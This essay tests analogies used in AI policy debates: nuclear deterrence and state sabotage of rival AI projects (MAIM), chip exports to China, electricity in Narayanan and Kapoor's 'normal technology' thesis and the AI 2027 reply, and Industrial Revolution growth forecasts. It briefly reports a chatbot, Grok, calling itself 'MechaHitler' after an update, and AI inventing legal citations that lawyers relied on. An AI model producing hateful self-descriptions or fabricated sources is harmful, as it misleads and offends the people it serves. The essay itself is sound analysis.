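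Klyman and Piliero do not want governments to "copy and paste from the nuclear playbook". AI comes mostly from private firms, which built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. It also has no clear boundary between peaceful and harmful use, whereas a country can run reactors without making bomb-grade material. They would rather restrict what states do with AI. Their precedents include a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, an American-Soviet agreement on naval incidents, and the Outer Space Treaty.

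Hacking resembles AI in the respects they stress, because private individuals can write and copy the tools. Warships and satellites don't share these features, but the two authors answer that an agreement about conduct can last even as the technology changes. That justifies the difference in treatment if other countries can observe the conduct. A navy can see a ship come dangerously close, but a government may never find out who ran a disinformation campaign. The pledge by Obama and Xi shows that rivals can promise restraint, but it doesn't show that they will keep the promise.

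### Deterring a project before it succeeds

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate. If each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, neither gains by attacking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists covert sabotage, cyberattacks and physical attacks as the possible means.

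Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, and his paper credits deterrence with part of the success in avoiding nuclear war. Someone can therefore take the danger of AI seriously and still accept deterrence. Klyman and Piliero credit dialogue. Both could have helped, but the absence of nuclear war does not show how much each contributed.

Mutual assured destruction deters states from using weapons they already have, and an attack with those weapons would be obvious. MAIM has to deter a state from finishing a project, so that state's rivals must notice the project and act in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the same difficulty but still finds much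 of value in Cold War thinking about deterrence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values success at 100 points and would lose 20 if its rivals sabotaged the project. With a 10 percent chance of finishing before they act, it would lose 8 points on average, so it has reason to hold back. If secrecy raises that chance to 30 percent, it would gain 16 points on average, and the threat no longer deters it. Secrecy helps much less against nuclear retaliation, because a country that still has some of its weapons after a surprise attack can strike back.

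*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects more broadly that MAIM is "a poor analogy" because it does not produce a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. It also predicts that uncertainty will cause miscalculation. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. These differences are relevant because they bear directly on whether the threat would keep the peace. They do not affect the argument that AI could be as deadly as nuclear weapons, and they might strengthen the case for a treaty with inspections, which would make each side's work easier to see.

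According to MIRI, MAIM can work only if outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and stop it early enough to prevent AI that is smarter than humans. Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes depend on the same assumption, because an attacker has to find a datacenter before bombing it. A pessimist who rejected MAIM because AI work is hard to observe, but counted on airstrikes to enforce a treaty, would need to explain how the treaty made the work easier to observe. Inspections could make it easier, but only in countries that had signed.

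In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would therefore probably threaten sabotage in any case, and their aim is to make those threats more stable. This reply relies less on the Cold War, because it is a prediction about how threatened governments behave. But it also supports a weaker conclusion, since sabotage could be likely even if it would not keep the peace.

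The original paper also rejects comparisons between AI and electricity, ordinary software or the printing press because they do not emphasize national security. Applied generally, this reasoning would exclude any comparison that omits an important feature of AI, including the nuclear one, which omits AI's everyday usefulness and its possible ability to act for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues are justified in treating the comparisons differently as long as they are discussing conflict between states, where the nuclear case is more informative than the printing press. The same reason would not show that nuclear weapons are the best guide to AI in general.

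### Chips, uranium and North Korea

In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected to US moves to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* quotes him more fully, with an "I don't know" before the comparison, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) adds that he imagined the sellers bragging that Boeing made the casings.

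Amodei's joke about the casings questioned the idea that selling chips abroad strengthens American influence by making other countries build on American technology, according to Analytics India Magazine (2026). His comparison shows that supplying part of a dangerous product is not automatically a national success. A listener could easily conclude that an H200 is nearly as dangerous as a warhead, which the comparison does not show. Amodei did not reject a rival analogy in the remark, so it is not enough to tell whether he applies a double standard.

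Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded that April in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel repeated a version of Amodei's remark, Huang said that comparing AI to anything of the kind was "lunacy". Patel then compared computing power to enriched uranium, which has both good and bad uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy". He later gave a reason: "it's a chip that they can make themselves".

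Whether China can make its own chips affects how much a refusal to sell would achieve. But countries can also learn to enrich uranium, and withholding it may still delay them. Patel wanted such a delay so that American companies could repair their software before China could widely deploy models able to find its weaknesses. He said Huawei's chip had only a half to a third of the H200's performance, and Huang answered that China uses twice as many. The value of export controls depends on which of them is right about Chinese supply, and that can't be determined by comparing chips to uranium.

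Huang's comparisons hold up reasonably well under the test. He argued that policies like the one Patel favored had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. His rule was that withholding a product fails if the buyer can make it, and telecommunications fits that rule because foreign companies could make the equipment. When Patel mentioned that Tesla cars and iPhones had not locked Chinese customers into American products, Huang replied that drivers can easily change brands but software developers cannot easily change computing systems. He cited the lasting success of the x86 and ARM chip designs, which fits that distinction. He applied his standards evenly, although his stated reasons do not justify words like "lunacy".

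Huang gave a weaker reason at Stanford. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, he said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his family, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. This doesn't address Amodei's comparison, which was about exporting advanced AI processors to a rival state. Processors that are harmless in a home computer may be dangerous when a government has many thousands of them.

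Huang also argued that Patel's logic would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. Patel accepted part of this, noting that the United States already restricts exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. He treated the cases evenly by applying his rule to memory chips and accepting the result. He could also have argued that electricity is different, because withholding an input works only if the other side is short of it, and he had said earlier in the interview that China has plenty.

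Patel's weakest claim was that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Klyman and Piliero describe American nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. That fuel is uranium enriched to a low level. The nuclear precedent therefore supports selling chips under conditions at least as well as refusing to sell them. Such conditions would be harder to enforce for chips, because reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while the chips that train a medical model can train a hacking model without modification.

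## Is the comparison with electricity tested as strictly as its rivals?

Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power only in passing. Their main comparison is with electricity, which they use to predict how fast AI will change the economy. Their critics prefer other comparisons, such as teenagers learning to drive and lawyers consulting paralegals. The same test applies to both sides' comparisons.

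In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion follows as use grows and organizations adapt. Each stage has its own speed, so rapid invention need not bring rapid economic change. This is why they expect AI's diffusion to take decades.

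### Forty years of dynamos

A dynamo is a machine that generates electric current. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, according to whom dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The delay arose roughly as follows:

1. Factory owners who had relied on a steam engine put an electric motor in its place.
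2. They gained little, because their machines still stood where the old engine's shafts and belts had reached them.
3. Some owners then redesigned the whole factory around production lines.
4. Each industry had to learn by experiment how to organize the work and control the new processes.
5. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners also had to hire and train people differently.

Large gains came only after these changes. Learning to use electricity well took much longer than learning to generate it.

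Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap in AI. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. Delays can also occur when a product works. For example, much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so each one may have to work out for itself how AI can help.

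They describe their forecast as the median outcome. That is a claim about probability, so it needs more support than a single example. They add computers and the internet, which also took several decades. But their forecast is mainly about the pace of the changes, with little about the form they will take. In the writer Derek Thompson's summary of their view, the normal effects of a new technology include bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos". Because the comparison fits so many outcomes, it is hard to refute without a sudden break with the past.

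### A ranking of species

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. They also reject a popular picture that ranks species by intelligence and puts AI far above humans, arguing that intelligence is poorly defined, especially between species, and does not fit on a single scale. They also call intelligence the wrong thing to measure, because what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

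Applied as a general rule, the complaint about measurement would exclude any comparison that depends on a quantity with no single scale. It would allow comparisons based on the dynamo's delay, which is measured in years, but not those based on power, because the ability to change one's environment has no single scale either. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that modern people have so much more power than their ancestors that the choice of scale hardly matters. But the same answer would also defend ranking species by intelligence, since a person outdoes a mouse on almost any measure of it. If they relied on this complaint alone, they would be applying a double standard.

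Their point about power is stronger. If tools explain most of the difference between ancient and modern people, a ranking of brains is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. But they also say that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The 2026 post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is close to true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Its author points to chess, where teams of a human and a computer were once said to beat any computer alone, but the human became useless around 2013.

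Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines have won at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas. The critic replies that speed was not the obstacle in predicting protein shapes, where AI raised accuracy from about 40 percent to about 90 percent. Both examples show that it can be misleading to treat "people with AI" as a unit, since the people may contribute almost nothing, but neither shows what will happen in law or politics.

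Electricity has no aims, so comparing AI with it also means assuming that AI will remain a tool. That assumption doesn't affect an argument about how soon companies will reorganize. An argument that people will stay in control would be circular if it relied on the comparison, but there Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other evidence, such as auditing, monitoring and the fail-safes that engineers build into other complex systems.

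### Wiring, software and successors

Electricity differs from AI in at least three ways that might affect how fast they spread. The most obvious is that electricity needed power stations, cables and motors, while AI reaches people through devices they already own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) address this difference by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a product, for how long and for what. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to learn while computers got cheaper and connections faster. AI arrives all at once, but people still have to change their habits, and organizations change even more slowly.

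They conclude that instant access "probably made diffusion slightly faster". "Slightly" would be right if nearly all of the dynamo's 40 years went into redesigning factories, but an underestimate if much of that time went into building the electricity network and waiting for equipment to become affordable. They do not say how much of the delay each cause explains. The dynamo therefore shows that reorganization can hold back a technology for a long time, but the 40 years are not an estimate for AI.

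A second difference is that AI can write some of the software a company needs to use it, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Narayanan addressed this in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, saying that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. In his account, about a third of an engineer's work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing code, and a third is delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If AI eliminated the time spent writing and fixing code, an engineer could finish only one and a half times as much work, because the rest would take as long as before.

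The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked whether this only reflects the current stage of the technology. AI agents may learn to choose problems and check results, and new companies may organize themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan's figures describe what happens while AI speeds up one part of the job. If AI could take over the other parts, the difference from electricity would matter much more.

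The third difference is that people invented the technologies that came after electricity, whereas AI may increasingly do AI research, so that each generation helps build a better one (recursive self-improvement). Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity, though he adds that he is not particularly worried about it. This is even-handed, since they limit their favored comparison because of the difference that most threatens it.

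Some differences between AI and electricity may support the forecast that AI will spread slowly. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable". If that is right, cautious businesses should take longer to trust AI, but AI would also be harder to control.

### Hours, prices and personal computers

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a comparison that seems to count against their view. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this ignores how long people used each technology and how much it cost. Most people used AI so rarely that it took up 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and a personal computer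 was expensive. They conclude that AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer, depending on the measure.

They examine just as closely a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than several well-known services. They object that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until other people joined, that Spotify at first required an invitation, and that Netflix charged a subscription. They add that Pokémon Go and Threads initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT without transforming the economy.

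All of these objections rely on the rule that comparing speeds is misleading if the two products faced different obstacles. The comparison with the dynamo breaks that rule. To get the full benefit of electricity, a factory owner had to pay for new equipment and often a new layout, while an office worker can try a chatbot for free. If the price of a computer makes AI's lead over computers less impressive, the price of an electric factory should make the dynamo's delay less informative about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor adjust for the price of computers but not for the price of electric factories.

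This doesn't matter for their claim that it is unclear whether technologies spread faster today than they used to, because anyone asking whether society has become quicker at absorbing new things should allow for price. Their account of why factories took so long also holds, because reorganizing a business is slow even when the new tool is cheap. In a forecast about AI, however, a low price is one reason to expect rapid use. They apply a double standard only if they use how long the dynamo took to spread through factories to estimate how long AI will take. Even then it is a mild one, since they also rely on regulation, safety and the slowness of institutions.

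Their point about hours raises a similar problem. They judge the dynamo by productivity, a demanding measure. The survey behind their AI figures also estimated a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of work hours, so the estimate seems to assume that AI makes each hour of use 25 percent more productive. If that assumption is right, AI had some effect within two years, whereas the dynamo took almost 40 years to show one. But the gain was calculated from reported use and might not appear in national statistics.

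*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the personal computer is the wrong comparison and instead compares AI to smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years rather than decades. These do resemble chatbots in how people get access to them. But the paper measures how soon people started using a technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor measure how soon organizations changed because of it. Social media spread quickly but changed organizations slowly. Narayanan himself said that it had massive effects on society for well over a decade before researchers and policymakers caught up. Slow organizational change is reassuring about sudden mass unemployment, but not about harms that begin as soon as people use a product.

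### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is a scenario in which AI overtakes people at nearly every task within about two years. Its authors replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote the essay on isolated demands for rigor.

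The reply, by the AI 2027 team, disputes six of the essay's claims. The team disagrees most about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years. The comparison with electricity matters for the first disputed claim, that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had supported that claim partly with evidence that people are slow to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. The reply calls this a "relic of the 2010s AI debate". A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in those days had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff. A doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a treatment plan can just type it in, and may never tell the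 hospital.

They argue that the most aggressive adopters, not the most conservative ones, will determine the speed of adoption. Their opening example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after a careless update. Its owner then restored it, and it went on serving millions of people.

Evidence from cautious institutions alone is misleading, and so is evidence from reckless adopters alone, unless there is some reason why the reckless ones decide the outcome. For AI research there is such a reason. The scenario depends mainly on AI companies, along with governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use its newest model in its own research without waiting for cautious institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. The wider economy is different, because one modern factory could not raise a country's productivity. Looking at the boldest adopters is therefore justified when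 asking whether a few companies could speed up AI research, but not when asking how soon most businesses will change.

The figures for doctors depend heavily on what a survey counts. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says this feels right. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but sometimes only to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The 76 and 12 percent figures are too far apart to describe the same behavior among the same kind of doctor. Alexander's impression is weak evidence for the higher figure, since doctors in the center of the AI industry are probably unusual.

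The AI 2027 team also mentions a study which found that AI made programmers less productive. They call this "hilarious if true" and say it only helps their case, because a tool that really worked would spread even faster. But the study supports Narayanan and Kapoor at least as well, since it suggests that a tool can spread widely without helping its users. If the team would also have counted a rise in productivity as support, no result could have counted against them.

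### Teenage drivers, Mozart and paralegals

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. The AI 2027 authors reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. They infer that AI could learn faster if it learned more from each example.

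One teenager learning to drive shows that no law of nature makes it take decades, but the comparison is weaker as a forecast. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles commented that students turn corners correctly without knowing how, perhaps because they connect abilities they already have to a new machine. AI may lack those abilities. The comparison also leaves out the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor stressed. Even if a car learned to drive in twenty hours, a company would have to show that it drove reliably before putting thousands of copies on the road, all with the same faults.

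In reply to the complaint about measuring intelligence, AI 2027 agrees that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This answers the complaint, as comparing a person with a mouse would, but it doesn't show that AI will ever be as far above people as Mozart was above the shrew.

To support this, they argue that there is no reason to think human ability is the highest possible. Assuming that it is, they say, would be like learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The same reader answered that running records improve by smaller and smaller amounts, so athletes are a poor example of unlimited progress. The running example still shows that today's best performance need not be the limit, but it is not evidence that AI will far exceed that performance.

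The paralegal analogy is most relevant to diffusion. According to the AI 2027 authors, AI is so general and so similar to humans in some ways that it is "near-trivial to integrate" into work, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. This explains why lawyers can start using a chatbot without redesigning their offices, a relevant difference from the electric motor. But the same authors note that lawyers have been caught citing cases that AI made up. A lawyer who must check every citation is not delegating the work as she would to a paralegal she trusts.

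The AI 2027 authors objected that the sepsis tools are unlike modern AI. Paralegals are also unlike it, because they can remember a client's case for years and can lose their jobs over a mistake. The authors admit that AI is not yet a full replacement for such workers, so they are justified in using the comparison to show that AI is easy to start using, but it would not justify a forecast that law firms will soon be organized differently.

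### Where the two teams now agree

Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer the reply point by point, because they felt it "mostly talks past us". But in November 2025 they and three of the AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries gradually handing over tasks as they come to trust it. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

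The AI 2027 authors had earlier said that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. They can hold both views only by distinguishing how fast people start using AI from how fast industries come to depend on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their comparison has a limit, but a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum still objected in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* that "normal" is the wrong word for a view in which AI may gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do.

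The remaining dispute is mostly about when strong AGI will arrive and what it will take to build it. At the time of the statement, the three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 more years. They think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. The history of electricity cannot settle this dispute, because it includes no machine that could do research.

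### What the adoption figures show

The two teams have cited many figures on how far AI has spread. Most support AI 2027 on how quickly people start to use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how little has changed as a result.

| Figure | Cited by | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year | AI Futures Project | AI 2027 authors, though it does not show how much they used it |
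| 62 percent of programmers in one survey used AI to help write code | AI Futures Project | AI 2027 authors, with the same limitation |
| 51 percent of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project | AI 2027 authors, and more strongly, because it measures frequency |
| ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but only about 200 million a year later | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 authors at first, then Narayanan and Kapoor |
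| Under 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release | Narayanan and Kapoor | Narayanan and Kapoor, until the product changed |

The last figure is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks. They report that OpenAI greatly increased the use of thinking models when it released GPT-5, which chooses a suitable model automatically, and they count this as an example of the slow work of turning models into products. But the release also shows that an AI company can sometimes remove an obstacle for everyone at once, without waiting for users to learn anything, whereas a power company could not have rearranged its customers' factories overnight.

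AI adoption by firms looks more like the history of electricity. In US Census data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although adoption often speeds up before it levels off, and a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or the firm has rebuilt its whole operation around it.

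Software is the closest parallel to the dynamo. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and according to MIT Sloan's account of their work, downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan's division of an engineer's work into thirds implies a similar result. If writing code takes a third of the time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, total output rises by about 27 percent. The close match may be a coincidence, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding.

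This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, since most of the extra code has not led to extra products. Yet a 30 percent rise in releases within a few years is more than early factory owners gained from electric motors. AI 2027 can also reply that the remaining obstacles are the parts of the job that AI cannot do yet. Today's figures would look the same whether those obstacles disappear soon or last for decades.

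## Which lessons from the Industrial Revolution does each side use?

The Industrial Revolution changed a whole economy, and people on every side of the AI debate find support in it. British economic growth rose to a higher rate and stayed there, but the rise was slow. Wages lagged behind output for decades, and Parliament was slow to change laws that suited the older economy. Eventually, most people became far better off. There is evidence for all five lessons, so it is reasonable to cite any of them, but it is a double standard to cite one and dismiss another for a reason that applies to both.

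### Steam, output and wages

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) measured steam's effect using growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources, such as extra machinery and cheaper power. He found that steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to that growth before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Steam engines did not supply as much power as water until 1830.

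Cost explains much of the delay in adopting steam. For the same amount of power, Watt's engine burned about six times as much coal as the best engines of the early twentieth century, so water power remained competitive for many purposes. High-pressure engines burned less coal but needed better boilers, and they were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farms used almost none.

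In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

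The table gives Allen's growth rates in percent a year. The steam figures, in percentage points a year, come from Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). They are a little higher after 1850 than those in his 2003 draft.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages | Contribution of steam, including railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
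| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.20 (1830–1850) |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.41 (1850–1870), 0.31 (1870–1910) |

The growth rate of output per worker roughly quadrupled, but this took most of a century. Steam had its greatest effect almost 100 years after Watt's patent, and even then it accounted for less than half of the growth. Anyone who likens AI to the steam engine therefore can't credit the engine with the whole acceleration.

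Allen explains the lag in wages by the demand for capital. Inventions made machinery more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their profits. Once the economy had built up the capital the new technology required, wages began to rise with output. He gives less weight to the Corn Laws, the restrictions on grain imports that kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846.

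Historians dispute how far wages lagged behind output. Crafts corrects Allen's figure for the growth in output per worker from 46 to 39 percent, and notes that two other estimates of the rise in real wages over the same years are 35 and 46.5 percent, compared with Allen's 12. Allen had already rejected earlier work by Gregory Clark, who made the higher estimate, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. Using Allen's own wage series with newer output data, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840, while what a worker's wages could buy rose by 27 percent.

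Crafts disagrees more sharply with Allen about who gained. In Allen's figures, labor's share of national income fell from about 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, but in Crafts's it rose to 60 percent. Britain's manufactured exports, such as cotton cloth, became cheaper compared with the things workers bought. Wages therefore rose faster measured against what British firms produced than against what workers' families consumed, so living standards lagged behind output in his figures even though labor's share rose. Profits also took a growing share, but Crafts finds that the increase came mainly from landowners rather than workers.

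### Forecasts of faster growth

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides two million years of world output into three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He says this "weakly suggests" that a new mode might begin within the next century, with an economy that doubles in days. His short message about the same research, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a doubling time of between one month and four years.

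Three modes contain only two transitions, so "weakly" is the right word. Hanson also acknowledges the gradual pace of the Industrial Revolution, which he describes as the smoother of the two because industry complemented farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting. But other people may cite his result more confidently than he does. If they dismiss the lag in wages because historians dispute the data, they should discount Hanson's series far more, since it reaches back to times from which no economic records survive.

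Erdil and Besiroglu, who later helped to found Mechanize, make a more detailed case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They consider nine objections and concede that "long delays are indeed possible".

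Erdil and Besiroglu use the Industrial Revolution again when they discuss regulation. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the rules. Erdil and Besiroglu infer that governments would find it hard to restrict a technology expected to bring enormous economic gains.

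That is reasonable evidence about stopping a technology from crossing borders, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments can limit its use at home, which Britain was not trying to do. It is not evidence of rapid growth either, because a technology can escape every legal restriction and still spread slowly. According to Crafts, steam did not overtake water power in the United States until the 1860s, because water had been cheaper in most places. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude only that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, so they do not misuse the example.

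In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how AI might speed up physical production. They first imagine AI directing human workers through cameras and microphones, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, but they tentatively estimate that it could double in about a year if AI could supply all the planning and design.

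They argue that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or used materials more efficiently, so there is no reason to expect shortages to cap it now. Applied generally, this reasoning implies that an obstacle will matter about as much as it did in the past. But slow adoption delayed the gains from both steam and electricity, so the same reasoning suggests that it will delay the gains from AI.

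Davidson and Hadshar's partial answer is that factories built and run by robots would need few people to change how they work. They also acknowledge that human adaptability and regulation could slow the earlier stage, in which AI directs people. Their treatment is fair if they are estimating how fast production could grow, but a forecast of how fast it will grow would also need an estimate of those delays.

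In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought podcast interview with Fin Moorhouse (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on biosecurity, estimates that an economy with free labor could double roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. A person who reposted the interview liked Binder's work but drew the same distinction, thinking it showed that such growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

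### "Growth sped up before, so it can again"

Some arguments that growth could speed up don't depend on a theory of how it would happen. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective": we may not trust any particular explanation of why growth sped up in the past, but we know that it did, so we should give some probability to it speeding up again.

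Suppose an advocate of explosive growth starts from this argument, and a critic points out that the last acceleration in growth took most of a century. The advocate replies that steam engines were heavy machines, whereas AI is software that anyone can copy in seconds.

The slow pace of the Industrial Revolution matters if the advocate predicts growth of 30 percent a year within two decades, but not if the advocate claims only that growth could speed up again. Stated as a general rule, the advocate's reason for ignoring the pace is that a lesson from the Industrial Revolution does not apply to AI if it depended on machines that people had to build and install one by one. But the acceleration also depended on such machines, including looms, engines and railways, so the rule would exclude it too. Unless the advocate has a further reason to treat the two differently, keeping the acceleration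 and discarding its pace is a double standard.

The advocate could add a cause of acceleration, proposed by Erdil and Besiroglu, that does not depend on heavy machinery. Nineteenth-century factory owners could reinvest their profits in more machines, but they could not manufacture more workers. If AI can do human work, its owners can buy more of it, then use the extra output to pay for still more AI workers and for research that makes all of them more productive.

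Accelerating growth does not require perfect returns. Suppose a 10 percent increase in machines and AI workers raises output by only 7 percent because some other resource is scarce. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth still accelerates because the research makes up the difference, but it would not if output rose by only 6 percent. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that explosive growth follows trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions, and that slightly weaker returns would bring growth back to normal. In the model, returns can weaken more than that before growth stops accelerating, but there is still a threshold, and nobody has measured which side of it an AI economy would fall on.

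The advocate would also have to separate the causes of the delay, because AI avoids only some of them by being software. The yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from about £33 in 1760 to £4 in 1910, before adjusting for inflation, halving about every 50 years. Erdil and Besiroglu say that the cost of computing halves about every two and a half years. Crafts also wrote that "there was no equivalent to Moore's Law in the age of steam", referring to the long-running trend toward cheaper and more powerful chips. Since cost was the main reason steam spread so slowly, the advocate can fairly expect AI to spread faster. But factories also took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and copying software doesn't shorten that kind of delay.

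Much of the economy also consists of physical things, such as houses, food and transport. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up later than software and more slowly at first, because it takes longer to build a factory than to copy a program. Anyone who cites software to argue for explosive growth therefore also has to appeal to robots, or argue that growth can explode without them.

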